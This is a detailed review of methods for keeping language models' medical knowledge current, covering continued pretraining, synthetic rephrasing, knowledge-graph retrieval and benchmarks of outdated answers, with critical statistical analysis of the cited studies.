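With repeated statements, the models scored 26 to 28 points higher on stating the fact than on applying it, so they could often state a fact they couldn't apply. With varied examples, the gap was 3 to 4 points. Repeating the statement for eight times as long gave no consistent improvement on the harder questions. Twenty-four differently worded recall and paraphrase prompts narrowed the gap from 27.4 points to 5.4, although none of them showed the fact being applied. The experiments used supervised fine-tuning, and also tested a method in which the model imitates a copy of itself that has the fact in its prompt, so they are indirect evidence about continued pretraining.

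Abonizio and colleagues tested continued pretraining on only 117 news articles from 2023 and 2024, all later than Llama 2's September 2022 training cutoff, and used 468 questions about them. They trained the seven-billion-weight chat version of Llama 2, passing over the text twice in each run. Training on the articles as published gave only a modest gain. Adding rephrased copies raised accuracy steadily as the number of copies grew to 40, and copies in several styles (simple, encyclopaedic, terse, question and answer) worked better than plain paraphrases. With all the styles, the trained model scored within a few points of the same model when it was given the correct article to read.

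That last result may be partly an artefact. GPT-4o wrote both the test questions and some of the rephrasings, so the training text may have included questions much like those in the test. Without the question-and-answer style, accuracy fell to about the level of text retrieval that fetched short chunks of the articles. Llama 2 did roughly as well when it wrote its own rephrasings, which suggests that the benefit came more from variety than from GPT-4o's knowledge.

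The thesis *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) found that the benefit of each additional rephrased copy of a small document collection dropped quickly. Its alternative, EntiGraph, extracts the entities in a set of documents, links them in a graph, and has a language model write new text about the connections. Training on 455 million tokens of this synthetic text gave 80% of the accuracy gain that came from having the documents available when answering. The graph is used only to write the training text, and the finished model does not use it. A curated medical graph could play the same role and would supply links that no single paper states.

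A model may be able to recite a fact and still not use it in its other answers. For example, it may learn that H&M has left Russia and still recommend its shop in Moscow. Li and Goyal wrote fictitious news about 1,000 real people, companies and other entities, with five articles for each change, and mixed it with real news to make 55.7 million tokens. They then continued the pretraining of Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B on this text. Every version of continued pretraining scored below 2% on questions that required the kind of inference in the H&M example. By analogy, a model could learn that the Task Force withdrew its aspirin advice and still put aspirin in a prevention plan for a 55-year-old.

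### Medical language comes before medical facts

A falling loss doesn't show that a model has learned facts, because most of the words in a medical paper reflect style and grammar. *MedLLM* (2026), a very small model with 0.1 billion weights, is an extreme case. Continued pretraining halved its perplexity (a measure of how poorly it predicts each next token) on medical text, but it scored only 27.9% on MedMCQA, a set of four-option questions from Indian medical entrance exams, where guessing scores 25%.

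Doll, Schulze Buschhoff and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Continual Pre-Training Help?*, found a milder version of this pattern in larger models. They trained eight Qwen models, with 0.5 to 8 billion weights, on 9.5 billion tokens of German medical web text. At 18 points during training, they tested each model and used GPT-5 mini to judge its answers against the original model's. The trained models reached 90% of their eventual gain in these comparisons after a median of 1.7 billion tokens, compared with 3.5 billion for accuracy on multiple-choice questions. The difference was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.06, from six models), but a measure of vocabulary change that didn't rely on a judge also levelled off early, at 1.9 billion tokens.

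A developer who stops training early may therefore get a model that sounds more like a doctor without knowing much more medicine. Its mistakes would be harder to spot, and it would score higher on tests based on which answers raters prefer. Doll and colleagues conclude that continued pretraining alone is probably not the most effective method where factual precision matters most, and they recommend combining it with retrieval.

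### Updating six models with newer web text

*Time-Incremental Continued Pretraining of LLMs* (Öncel, Ali and colleagues, 2026) is the most thorough recent test of continued pretraining as a way to update models. The researchers used six open models with one to eight billion weights. Five have a training cutoff of December 2023, and Gemma 3 1B has one of August 2024. They continued pretraining each model on educational web pages crawled after its cutoff, up to mid-2025. They then tested the models on Daily Oracle, a benchmark of true/false and multiple-choice questions generated from each day's news, and separated questions about events before each model's cutoff from those about events after it.

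They report macro-F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and is the plain average of the F1 scores for each possible answer, such as "true". An answer's F1 score combines how often the model is right when it gives that answer with the share of questions with that answer that it gets right. A program that always answered "true" would get half of a balanced true-or-false test right but score only 0.33, because macro-F1 penalises favouring one answer.

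| Model | Original training text (tokens) | Change in macro-F1, events before cutoff | Change in macro-F1, events after cutoff | True/false after cutoff: newly right | Newly wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo2 7B | 4 trillion | +0.06 | +0.09 | 25.3% | 13.1% |
| Gemma 3 1B | 2 trillion | +0.04 | +0.07 | 20.6% | 15.6% |
| OLMo2 1B | 4 trillion | +0.05 | +0.05 | 21.5% | 16.7% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 9 trillion | +0.02 | +0.04 | 18.1% | 13.2% |
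| Llama 3.1 8B | 15 trillion | 0.00 | +0.02 | 16.0% | 14.2% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 9 trillion | −0.01 | −0.01 | 10.7% | 11.8% |

On events after the cutoff, macro-F1 rose by 0.043 on average, and five of the six models improved. Models originally trained on less text for their size tended to gain more, although Llama 3.1 8B doesn't fit that pattern and six models are too few to establish it. The researchers reported the best of several learning rates (the size of each weight adjustment) for each model, which probably overstates the gains a little.

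A model can lose correct answers even when its average accuracy rises. On Daily Oracle's 4,875 true/false questions about events after December 2023, training changed 25.3% of OLMo2 7B's answers from wrong to right and 13.1% from right to wrong, so the model lost roughly one correct answer for every two it gained. The net gain is 12.2 percentage points, though a separate table in the paper reports a nine-point rise in accuracy on these questions, from 54% to 63%. Some of the lost answers were probably lucky guesses, because 54% is little better than chance.

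It is less clear how much of the gain comes from new facts. Öncel and colleagues also wrote questions from pages published after the training text ended, so the models could not have read about the events. Macro-F1 rose on these questions too, by 0.028 on average. The two sets of questions differ, so one gain can't be subtracted from the other, but a good part of the improvement seems to come from something broader than stored events, such as familiarity with the people and disputes in recent news. The test covers business, politics and the arts, not medicine, and it doesn't separate out facts that replaced older ones.

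One update used a single machine with eight Nvidia H200 processors and 6 billion tokens of text, about 0.15% of OLMo2 7B's original training text. A less carefully filtered collection of 40 billion tokens helped only OLMo2 1B, and only slightly. In the two models that the researchers checked during training, scores levelled off within the first third of the run, so shorter runs might be enough. These are small models, and the computing needed for each token grows with the number of weights. In Doll and colleagues' experiments, the improvement in answer quality per unit of computing fell about tenfold from the smallest models to the largest. If a guideline body changed its advice every few months, each change would require a new run, whereas a curator can edit a graph entry in minutes.

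### What an update costs in old knowledge

Öncel and colleagues did not see catastrophic forgetting, in which new training wipes out much of what a model knew. On events before the cutoff, macro-F1 rose by 0.027 on average, and average scores on 13 general tests stayed within 0.01 of the originals. One likely reason is that the training text repeated a good deal of old material, since only 30% to 40% of the web addresses in the new crawls had not been crawled before.

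Across 191 combinations of model, question set and training settings, each additional answer that changed from wrong to right still came with about 0.6 that changed from right to wrong. Higher learning rates increased both, and for Gemma 3 1B a moderate rate was the best compromise. No setting produced large gains with almost no losses. A hospital that updated its model this way could get a wrong answer to a question the model had answered correctly a month earlier, with no warning of the change.

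Repeated updates did not worsen performance in the one model the team tested, Llama 3.2 3B. The team gave it three successive updates, each with six months of web text. Its macro-F1 on events before the cutoff went from 0.536 to 0.535. On events from the first half of 2025, it rose from 0.507 to 0.589, about the same as after a single update with all the text.

Results are much worse when old material isn't mixed into the training. O'Neill and colleagues taught Qwen3 4B 20 invented facts one at a time and then asked about the first 19. The model answered 1% of the questions correctly when every fact came as a repeated statement and 46% when every fact came as varied examples. The difference depended on how the later facts were taught. In a separate experiment, the model still remembered a fact after learning ten more about 45% of the time if the later facts came as varied examples and about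 8% of the time if they came as repeated statements, however it had learned the original fact. The repeated statements also moved the weights further, which may explain part of the difference.

Medical updates may be especially likely to cause forgetting, because they concern drugs and diseases that the model already knows. *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic* (2026) fine-tuned OLMo 2 1B on documents stating new facts and tracked its recall of facts it already knew. Recall of the old facts fell in every run. It later recovered when the new facts concerned invented people, but when they concerned real entities, it kept declining even after the model had learned every new fact.

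Specialised training can also reduce general knowledge. According to the *MedGemma Technical Report* (2025), Google's 27-billion-weight medical model beat Gemma 3, the general model it came from, on both parts of AgentClinic, a test of simulated consultations. But on MMLU Pro, a broad academic exam, the medical model scored 60.2% and Gemma 3 scored 67.5%.

### Do medical models beat their base models?

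BioBERT set the pattern in 2019 by continuing BERT's pretraining on text from PubMed and from PMC, the National Library of Medicine's archive of free full-text articles. PubMedBERT was instead trained from scratch on medical text. Its creators argued that BERT's fixed vocabulary, built for general text, was the main obstacle to continued pretraining, according to *A Causal Language Modeling Detour Improves Encoder Continued Pretraining* (2026). In 2023, PMC-LLaMA applied continued pretraining to Meta's LLaMA, a model that predicts the next word, using biomedical papers and medical textbooks, and then added supervised fine-tuning. In 2024, BioMistral continued the pretraining of the French company Mistral's seven-billion-weight model on PMC articles.

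The added medical text was not always more recent. Clinical Camel, a model built on Llama 2, was trained on 20,000 PubMed articles published before 2021, so none could have contained the 2022 aspirin advice.

*Medical Adaptation of Large Language and Vision-Language Models* (Jeong, Garg and colleagues, 2024) found little benefit from continued pretraining. Jeong and colleagues compared seven medical language models with their base models on 13 sets of multiple-choice or yes/no/maybe questions. They chose the best prompt for each model separately, because a prompt that suits one model can handicap another. The medical model was significantly better in 12.1% of comparisons and significantly worse in 38.2%, and the rest were ties. Only BioMistral consistently beat its base model, and both scored poorly. Jeong and colleagues suggested that the general models already knew much of the medicine.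 These results cover models from 2023 and 2024, which have since been replaced. Warner and colleagues left most older medical models out of *Medmarks* because they were badly outdated.

The 2026 comparison in *Medmarks* (Warner et al.) was more favorable to medical models. It measured each model's win rate, a score from 0 to 1 for how the model compares with the others, averaged over 19 benchmarks with checkable answers.

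| Medical model | Base model or general counterpart | Win rate, general model | Win rate, medical model |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedGemma 4B | Gemma 3 4B | 0.321 | 0.378 |
| MedGemma 27B | Gemma 3 27B | 0.461 | 0.502 |
| Baichuan-M2 32B | Qwen 2.5 32B | 0.500 | 0.552 |
| AntAngelMed 100B | Ling Flash 2.0 | 0.517 | 0.552 |
| Baichuan-M3 235B | Qwen3 235B Thinking | 0.603 | 0.598 |

The AntAngelMed row is doubtful because another table in the same paper lists nearly the same scores for Ling Flash (0.487) and AntAngelMed (0.489). Unlike Qwen 2.5, Baichuan-M2 also writes out its reasoning before answering, so medical training may explain little of its lead. Baichuan-M3 scored slightly lower than Qwen3 here but higher on open-ended questions, 0.568 to 0.516.

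These gains are weak evidence about the effect of continued pretraining, because the medical models also went through other training stages that could have produced them. The *MedGemma 1.5 Technical Report* (2026) describes two further stages, in which the model learned to imitate larger teacher models and was then trained with rewards for good answers (reinforcement learning). *Baichuan-M2* (2025) lists a medical adaptation stage, supervised fine-tuning and several rounds of reinforcement learning. AntAngelMed's developers used continued pretraining, then supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning.

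Doll and colleagues come closer to isolating the effect of continued pretraining, because their only other step was to average each trained model's weights with those of the original so that it could still follow instructions. Multiple-choice accuracy generally improved modestly. On 180 HealthBench conversations, mostly machine-translated into German, only two of the eight models scored higher than they had before training, and these two also had the clearest gains in multiple-choice accuracy.

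### Why a learned fact is hard to remove

A model stores a fact, such as the advice to start aspirin at 55, across many weights, and each weight contributes to predictions on many subjects. A curator therefore can't delete the fact with one query, as they could delete a triple from a knowledge graph. Öncel and colleagues attribute the link between gains and losses to this overlap, because adjusting weights to store one fact also disturbs other facts that share them.

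Training on a correction makes the new wording more likely in contexts that resemble the new text, but it doesn't erase the old wording. An article about the 2022 aspirin guideline may change how the model completes "The Task Force now recommends" but barely affect how it completes "My father is 55 and wants to prevent a heart attack, so he should", which resembles years of older health columns. Li and Goyal suspect that this is why an updated model can store the new fact and still produce the old one.

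A fact can also persist in the weights when the model no longer seems to know it. O'Neill and colleagues found 54 cases in which a model trained on repeated statements of facts failed every question about an earlier fact. In the median case, the sentence stating that fact still kept 69% of the probability increase it had gained from training. About two thirds of the wrong answers included part of a fact the model had learned later, so the newer facts seem to have made the older one harder to recall without erasing it. The researchers did not show that the lost answers could be recovered. Knowledge editing targets single facts, but it can leave the old version recoverable.

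If a journal retracts a paper used in training, a developer can return to a copy of the model saved before that training and repeat all the later training without the paper, but this takes a lot of computation. A precaution that takes less is to store each update as a separate add-on using LoRA, a technique that leaves the original weights unchanged. In Öncel and colleagues' tests, large enough add-ons worked about as well as changing all the weights. Unloading an add-on removes the retracted finding along with everything else in that update, but it doesn't remove outdated advice from the model's original training.

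## What happened when one medical knowledge graph was used both ways?

Studies of continued pretraining and graph retrieval usually draw on different material, so a difference in their results may come from the facts supplied rather than the method of supplying them. Klila and colleagues tried to avoid this problem by using one knowledge graph, built from UMLS, for both methods. They turned the graph into training text for BERT and BioBERT, and had an eight-billion-parameter LLaMA 3 model consult it while answering questions. Their study, published at LREC in May 2026, is the closest thing to a direct comparison of the two methods.

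### Building the graph and the training text

The graph comes from the first UMLS release of 2024. Klila and colleagues kept the English names and dropped relations that link a concept to itself, which reduced the graph from 62.9 million relations to 34.2 million, linking 3.39 million concepts. Where a relation had no specific label in UMLS, they used its broader category, so some edges show little more than that two concepts are related.

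For the training text, the researchers wrote a block for each concept with its names, its type (such as "disease or syndrome") and a fragment for each of its relations. They also added 285,818 definitions. One fragment is "Autoimmune diseases cause of Autoimmune opsoclonus myoclonus", where the second term is a rare neurological disorder. The text has about 100 million words, and they trained BERT and BioBERT on it for one pass each.

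Klila and colleagues argue that because both methods start from the same release, the comparison isolates the effect of how a model gets the knowledge. The sizes cast some doubt on this. The text has 100 million words for 34.2 million relations, which is fewer than three words per relation, and the fragment above takes seven. The text can't have held every relation in that form, although the paper says it includes the full set. LLaMA could draw on the whole graph, so it probably had access to facts that BERT and BioBERT never read.

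For the other half of the study, software found the graph entries whose embeddings were closest to the question's, followed their links and put the resulting triples in LLaMA's prompt. The paper doesn't give the typical number of triples per prompt.

### The scores

The table gives all question-answering results as percentages of questions answered correctly. The BERT and BioBERT scores are averages over five runs, and each LLaMA score is a single figure. The last column is a rough 95% margin of error for the change, calculated from the published scores.

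| Model and method | Test (questions) | Without UMLS | With UMLS | Change in points | Change in right answers | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, continued pretraining | PubMedQA (500) | 50.7 | 53.0 | +2.3 | +11 | ±6.2 |
| BERT, continued pretraining | BioASQ (140) | 66.6 | 71.6 | +5.0 | +7 | ±10.8 |
| BioBERT, continued pretraining | PubMedQA (500) | 52.8 | 54.2 | +1.4 | +7 | ±6.2 |
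| BioBERT, continued pretraining | BioASQ (140) | 79.7 | 75.6 | −4.1 | −6 | ±9.7 |
| LLaMA 3 8B, graph retrieval | PubMedQA (500) | 51.2 | 54.4 | +3.2 | +16 | ±6.2 |
| LLaMA 3 8B, graph retrieval | BioASQ (140) | 75.0 | 80.0 | +5.0 | +7 | ±9.8 |

Klila and colleagues describe the two LLaMA gains as 6.25% and 6.67%, which are relative increases. In absolute terms they are 3.2 and 5 points.

The paper concludes that continued pretraining reliably improves a general model but has mixed effects on one already trained on biomedical text. It also concludes that graph retrieval matches or beats continued pretraining on question answering. But BERT and LLaMA each gained five points on BioASQ over their own baselines, and LLaMA beat UMLS-trained BioBERT on PubMedQA by 0.2 points, or one question.

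### Why seven answers are too few

The margins treat the scores with and without UMLS as if they came from separate sets of questions:

> margin = 1.96 × √( p₁(1 − p₁)/n + p₂(1 − p₂)/n )

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two scores as fractions, n is the number of questions, and 1.96 is the multiplier for 95% confidence. For LLaMA on BioASQ, p₁ is 0.75, p₂ is 0.80 and n is 140, which gives a margin of 0.098, or about 10 points. The five-point gain is therefore compatible with a true change between a loss of about 5 points and a gain of about 15. Every change in the table is smaller than its margin, including BioBERT's fall on BioASQ, so the study doesn't show that UMLS training harmed BioBERT. Averaging over five runs doesn't narrow these margins much, because every run uses the same 140 questions.

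This calculation is too pessimistic in one respect. The models with and without UMLS answered the same questions, and a question that both get right, or both get wrong, doesn't help show which is better. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends comparing two models question by question for this reason. *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (2020) explains that McNemar's test, the usual test for right-or-wrong answers, uses only the questions that one model gets right and the other gets wrong.

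On BioASQ, graph retrieval corrected seven more of LLaMA's answers than it spoiled. Klila and colleagues report only totals, so we can't tell how many answers changed in each direction, and the statistical significance depends on those numbers. If retrieval corrected seven answers and spoiled none, an exact version of McNemar's test gives a probability of about 0.016 that chance alone would produce a split at least this uneven. The probability is 0.039 for 8 corrected and 1 spoiled, and 0.065 for 9 and 2, which is above the customary threshold of 0.05. A split of 20 and 13 would be unremarkable.

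*Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) compared 40 pairs of language models and found that a paired test typically needed 2.15 times fewer questions than the formula for separate samples. If the same saving applied to LLaMA, the margin of error on its BioASQ gain would shrink from 9.8 points to about 6.7, and on its PubMedQA gain from 6.2 to about 4.2. Both gains would still be within the margin of error. The saving ranged from 1.33 to 5.39 times across the pairs, and near the top of that range the BioASQ gain would be significant.

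By the same calculation, an 80% chance of detecting a true rise from 75% to 80% requires about 1,100 questions if the samples are separate and roughly 500 if they are paired. The 140 questions in BioASQ are far too few in either case.

Klila and colleagues also tested BERT and BioBERT on four tasks other than question answering, two of which had thousands of test items. On extracting drug interactions from text (5,716 items), UMLS training raised BERT's score by 0.7 points and lowered BioBERT's by 0.7. On marking the patients, treatments and outcomes in trial abstracts (16,364 items), both models gained less than 0.3 points. Small effects are unsurprising because these tasks depend less on recalled facts, but the large changes all appear on small tests.

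### PubMedQA scores below "always yes"

All six PubMedQA scores in the table are below 55.2% (276 of 500), the score Jin and colleagues reported for always answering "yes". The best of the six, LLaMA with graph retrieval, corresponds to 272 correct answers.

The models may still have known something. A program that guessed at random, using "yes", "no" and "maybe" as often as the answer key does, would score about 43%. A model can score 54% by mixing its answers and getting a fair number of the "no" questions right, which takes more knowledge than always saying "yes", but accuracy alone can't distinguish the two. Macro-F1 would help. Jin and colleagues reported it alongside accuracy, but Klila and colleagues did not.

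Low scores are common when models are fine-tuned only on the 450 labelled questions that come with the test. BioBERT scored 57.0% that way in Jin and colleagues' own experiments, little better than always answering "yes". *The Effects of In-domain Corpus Size on pre-training BERT* (2022) reports 54.4% for BERT and 55.8% for PubMedBERT. When Jin and colleagues first fine-tuned BioBERT on a much larger set of automatically labelled questions, it reached 68.1%. Those extra questions raised BioBERT's score by 11 points, whereas the UMLS text changed it by 1.4.

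Results also depend on who runs the experiment. Gu, Tinn and colleagues (2020), in *Domain-Specific Language Model Pretraining for Biomedical Natural Language Processing*, assembled BLURB, the collection of tests from which Klila and colleagues took their question sets. They reported that ordinary BioBERT scored 60.2% on PubMedQA and 84.1% on BioASQ, while Klila and colleagues reported 52.8% and 79.7%. On both tests, this difference is larger than the change Klila and colleagues attribute to UMLS.

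The spread over the five runs is also odd. Klila and colleagues report a spread of exactly zero for three of the four BERT and BioBERT entries on PubMedQA, so all five runs got the same number right: 265 for BERT with UMLS training, 264 for BioBERT without it and 271 with it. Fine-tuning starts from random settings, and Gu and colleagues averaged ten runs on this test because its scores vary noticeably from one start to the next. The identical totals suggest that the runs shared a random starting point or were not independent in some other way, but the paper doesn't explain them. The models can't have been giving the same answer to every question, which would also produce zero spread, because always answering "yes" scores higher than any of them and always answering "no" would score only about 34%.

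BioASQ probably has a similar baseline problem. One team in the 2017 competition submitted "yes" for every yes-or-no question and called this a strong baseline, because most of the answers were "yes" (*Neural Question Answering at BioASQ 5B* (2017)). Klila and colleagues don't give the share of "yes" answers among their 140 questions, so the size of the problem is unknown. If reading any related material makes LLaMA more likely to say "yes", its score would rise on a test with mostly "yes" answers whether or not the triples held the answer. In the one example that the paper prints, about the drug ibudilast and multiple sclerosis, LLaMA switches from "no" to "yes" after reading a path that connects the two only through a shared terminology list.

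### Differences between the two halves of the study

The methods share a source, but almost everything else about the two experiments differs.

| | Continued pretraining | Graph retrieval |
|---|---|---|
| Model | BERT and BioBERT, from 2018 and 2019 | LLaMA 3 8B, from 2024 |
| Weights | About 100 million | About 8 billion |
| Original training | Filling in missing words | Predicting the next word |
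| Fine-tuning on the tests' own questions | Yes: 450 for PubMedQA, 670 for BioASQ | None |
| Runs reported | Five, with a spread | One figure, no spread |

Comparing the two halves by final score therefore mostly means comparing BERT with LLaMA. The paper notes that LLaMA with graph retrieval beats plain BioBERT on BioASQ, but the lead is only 0.3 points, less than one question, and LLaMA is about 80 times the size. Comparing the gains is fairer, but the margin of error on the difference between two gains is even larger, about 15 points on BioASQ.

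The two groups of models may also have had different tasks. In BLURB, each question comes with a passage (the abstract, for PubMedQA), and BERT-type models read the two together, so the test mainly measures reading comprehension. Klila and colleagues describe LLaMA's prompt as the question plus retrieved triples and don't mention the abstract. Without it, LLaMA would have had to predict what a single paper had found, which UMLS seldom records. On BioASQ, the BERT models may have been at a disadvantage because long passages were cut off. Gu and colleagues measured an average of 702 word fragments per question with the vocabulary BERT uses, and they cut the input at 512.

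Other models had already scored higher on the same questions. *BioMedLM* (2024) reports that its model, which has 2.7 billion weights and was trained only on biomedical text, reached 74.4% on PubMedQA and 95.7% on BioASQ after fine-tuning. It lists BioLinkBERT, a biomedical model with 340 million weights, at 72.4% and 94.9%, so small size alone doesn't explain the low scores of BERT and BioBERT. Extra facts may help a weak model more than one that can already answer most of the questions, so the gains for BERT and BioBERT may not carry over to stronger systems.

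Both halves also lack a control that would show whether a gain came from UMLS. For continued pretraining, this would be a model trained on another 100 million words of ordinary biomedical text. Klila and colleagues use BioBERT to represent training on specialised text, but it was trained on about 4.5 billion words, 45 times as many. They attribute BioBERT's mixed results to the UMLS text being small by comparison. That would explain a small gain, but not a fall on BioASQ, if the fall is real.

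For graph retrieval, the control would be a prompt with irrelevant triples or none. Zeng and colleagues ran a similar control on two older systems that pass UMLS triples to a separate neural network. On MedQA, QA-GNN scored between 37.5% and 38.7% with six different UMLS graphs and 37.4% with an empty one, a difference no larger than the variation between runs. Its successor, GreaseLM, did worse with an empty graph, scoring 36.7% compared with at least 37.7% with the UMLS graphs. These results don't transfer directly to LLaMA, which reads triples as text, but they show that a system can gain nothing from the contents of an attached medical graph.

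Klila and colleagues did not test text retrieval either. On versions of the same two tests, *Benchmarking Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medicine* (2024) found that retrieving medical text improved Llama 2's scores by 19.4% and 20.9%, about three times the relative gains from the UMLS graph. That study used a different model and different question sets, and PubMed holds articles closely related to many of the questions, so the comparison is only suggestive.

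### What the authors recommend

Klila and colleagues propose that developers use continued pretraining on structured facts to give a general model lasting competence in medicine, and graph retrieval when they need current, explainable answers or a system that is simple to run.

The first half of this advice rests on BERT's gains of 2.3 and 5.0 points, both within the margin of error. The second half rests on how graph retrieval works, since the study measured neither staleness nor hallucination. No question had both an old and a newer answer, the models gave only one-word labels, and the study did not distinguish confident errors from hesitant ones. Both question sets date from 2019 or earlier, so their answer keys would not reflect newer facts in a 2024 UMLS release.

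Klila and colleagues did not test whether a later release of their graph changed the answers, although four had appeared by the time of the conference. Zeng and colleagues ran QA-GNN with releases from 2020, 2021, 2022 and 2023. With each later release, the software matched different concepts in at least 99.4% of MedQA questions, but accuracy stayed within about a point, which is unsurprising because the exam mostly tests stable knowledge.

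The compute needed to retrain for each new release is also a weaker objection here than Klila and colleagues imply, because one pass over 100 million words is a small job for a model of BERT's size. A model as large as LLaMA would need much more, and they didn't try continued pretraining on it. They leave combinations of the two methods, such as training a model to make better use of retrieved triples, to future work.

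## How often are models' medical answers out of date, and why?

Klila and colleagues' tests could not detect stale answers, but researchers have recently used systematic reviews and successive editions of clinical guidelines to build several question sets that can. None of them tests a knowledge graph or isolates the effect of continued pretraining.

### Questions whose Cochrane verdict changed

Cochrane is an international organisation that pools the research on a medical question and often updates its reviews as new trials appear. Vladika, Dhaini and Matthes (2025), in *Facts Fade Fast*, collected the abstracts of the Cochrane reviews in PubMed from 2000 to January 2024. GPT-4o mini turned each review's objectives into a question and its conclusion into one of three verdicts: supported, refuted or not enough information. The set, MedRevQA, has 16,501 questions. Two annotators, one a physician,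 checked 100 of the questions and their verdicts, and judged 95% of the questions and 92% of the verdicts correct.

Most of the reviews (12,122) were never updated. The other 4,379 are successive versions of reviews on 1,535 questions, and the verdict changed for 512 of those questions, or one in three. These 512 make up a second set, MedChangeQA, and the annotators checked all of its verdicts by hand. In 2014, for example, Cochrane concluded that probiotics prevent necrotising enterocolitis, a severe bowel disease, in premature babies. By 2023 it considered the evidence too weak to guide practice. Mistral 24B answered "supported" and cited the 2014 review.

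The models saw only the question and had to choose a verdict. Vladika and colleagues scored the answers twice, once against the outdated verdicts and once against the latest ones. They also counted how often a model's answer matched the outdated verdict.

| Model | Macro-F1, outdated key | Macro-F1, latest key | Answers matching the outdated verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 34.1 | 31.1 | 39.4% |
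| Mistral 24B | 33.9 | 33.7 | 38.7% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 26.7 | 34.1 | 32.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 30.8 | 26.0 | 35.4% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 33.9 | 32.2 | 40.6% |
| OLMo 2 13B | 29.3 | 33.2 | 32.0% |
| PMC-LLaMA 13B | 35.9 | 33.1 | 37.3% |
| BioMistral 7B | 36.3 | 35.3 | 37.1% |

These models date from August 2023 to January 2025, and newer ones have replaced them. Between 32% and 41% of their answers were outdated, and six of the eight scored higher against the old answer key than against the new one.

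These shares are less striking when compared with random guessing, which would match the outdated verdict 33% of the time, since there are three to choose from, and get a macro-F1 of about 33 on either key. Only GPT-4o, Mistral and DeepSeek-V3 exceed 33% by more than the sampling error, about four points for 512 questions. Always answering "not enough information" would match the outdated verdict 46% of the time, so a model that often gives that answer looks more out of date than one that rarely does. The results show fairly clearly that the models didn't know the current verdicts, but they are weaker evidence that the models remembered the old ones.

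"Outdated" also covers more here than in the aspirin case. For 237 of the 512 questions, the old verdict was "not enough information", and a model that repeats it is too hesitant but isn't recommending a treatment that experts have dropped. Some wrong answers weren't stale. In 2006 Cochrane found too little evidence on whether people with sickle cell disease should routinely take preventive malaria drugs where malaria is common, and in 2019 it found a benefit. Llama 3.3 answered "refuted", which was not Cochrane's verdict in either version, although Vladika and colleagues present the answer as outdated.

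Of the models in the table, only PMC-LLaMA and BioMistral had continued pretraining on biomedical papers. Vladika and colleagues infer that this training included old Cochrane reviews along with new ones, because PubMed holds every version of a Cochrane abstract. Both models gave outdated verdicts about 37% of the time, in the middle of the range. The study did not test their base models, so we can't tell whether the extra training made them more or less stale. PMC-LLaMA mentioned Cochrane in 2,344 of its 16,501 answers on the full set and BioMistral in 2,067, while no general model did so in more than 901, which suggests that the training changed their style. Naming a review makes an answer look better founded, even if the review is out of date.

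Text retrieval helped somewhat. For each of the 512 questions, the researchers searched PubMed and added the abstract of the first result to the prompt. Macro-F1 against the latest verdicts rose by 3.2 points for DeepSeek-V3, 4.7 for Llama, 5.9 for Mistral, 8.7 for GPT-4o and 16.2 for Qwen, which was the weakest of the five without retrieval. The best score with retrieval was 42.2. The paper doesn't report how often the first result was the current review, an older version or something else, so the remaining errors could come from the search or from the models misreading the abstracts.

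### Questions from successive guidelines

Guan, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Lack Temporal Awareness of Medical Knowledge*, tested the same problem with guidelines. They used language models to link guidelines from PMC articles that the same organisation had issued on the same topic, which gave 3,411 series. Where they had the full text of both an earlier and a later edition, language models extracted recommendations that had changed, checked them and wrote a multiple-choice question about each. The resulting benchmark, TempoMed-Bench, has 721 questions.

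One question describes a Korean woman with a body mass index of 24.2, a large waist, diabetes and a fatty liver. Under the Korean obesity society's 2022 guideline she isn't obese, because the threshold is 25. The 2024 edition also includes waist size and related illness in its criteria, so under it she has clinical obesity. Each question names the organisation and the year. The options are the current advice, the outdated advice, two other plausible wrong answers and "I don't know". The researchers asked each question in three versions, with the options rearranged or relabelled.

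| Model | Current advice | Outdated advice | Distractor | Don't know | Invalid answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 70.7% | 15.1% | 2.9% | 2.5% | 8.9% |
| GPT-4.1 | 71.1% | 16.9% | 3.1% | 0.0% | 9.0% |
| GPT-4o | 45.0% | 7.6% | 1.7% | 36.7% | 9.1% |
| MedGemma 4B | 60.1% | 25.0% | 14.8% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 58.2% | 22.7% | 18.8% | 0.4% | 0.0% |

When GPT-5 answered incorrectly, it chose the outdated option 84% of the time, compared with the 33% expected from picking at random among the three wrong options. This is better evidence of staleness than the Cochrane results, though some of the distractors were easy to rule out. For example, in a question on safety checklists for radiotherapy, one distractor proposed removing human verification altogether.

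GPT-4o appears far worse than GPT-5 mostly because it declined to answer more than a third of the questions. When the models did choose an option, GPT-4o chose the current advice 83% of the time and GPT-5 80%. Because it declined so often, GPT-4o also gave half as many outdated answers overall as GPT-5. Which behaviour is safer depends on whether the person asking has another source to consult.

MedGemma 4B is Gemma 3 4B after Google's medical training, so this pair comes closer to a before-and-after comparison than anything in the Cochrane study. The medical version chose the current advice 1.9 points more often, the outdated advice 2.3 points more often and distractors 4.1 points less often. It was better at recognising advice that some guideline had given, but no better at telling which edition was current. With 721 questions, the first two changes are well within sampling error, and the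 third is about as large as the error. Google's medical training also included more than continued pretraining, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of that step.

All the models were less accurate on newer guidelines. Accuracy fell roughly in a straight line by year of issue, with no sudden drop at a model's training cutoff. Models still answered many questions correctly about guidelines issued after their cutoff. Trials and reviews often point to a change years before a guideline adopts it, which may account for some of these correct answers. The answer options may also give away the correct one if newer advice tends to sound more thorough.

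A second test changed only the year in the question, so that the older edition became the right answer. Accuracy fell to between 25% and 54% of its former level, with GPT-4.1 answering 27% of these questions correctly and GPT-5 38%. In a third test, the researchers asked whether a statement agreed with the latest guideline on or before a given year, for every year from 2000 to 2026. A model with accurate knowledge of the history would change its answer once, in the year of the revision. The sample appears to have been 55 guideline changes, judging by the published percentages. GPT-5 switched at the right time for two of them, and its answers followed no coherent pattern for 43. MedGemma 4B agreed with both the old and the new statement in every year for 29 of the 55.

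### Does searching fix it?

Guan and colleagues also gave GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 search tools through either ToolUniverse, a collection of biomedical tools that a model can call, including PubMed and web searches, or Biomni, a ready-made research agent that runs on top of a language model. They summarise the effect as a change of between −3.15 and +14.14 points, but that range mixes questions about current advice with questions about superseded advice.

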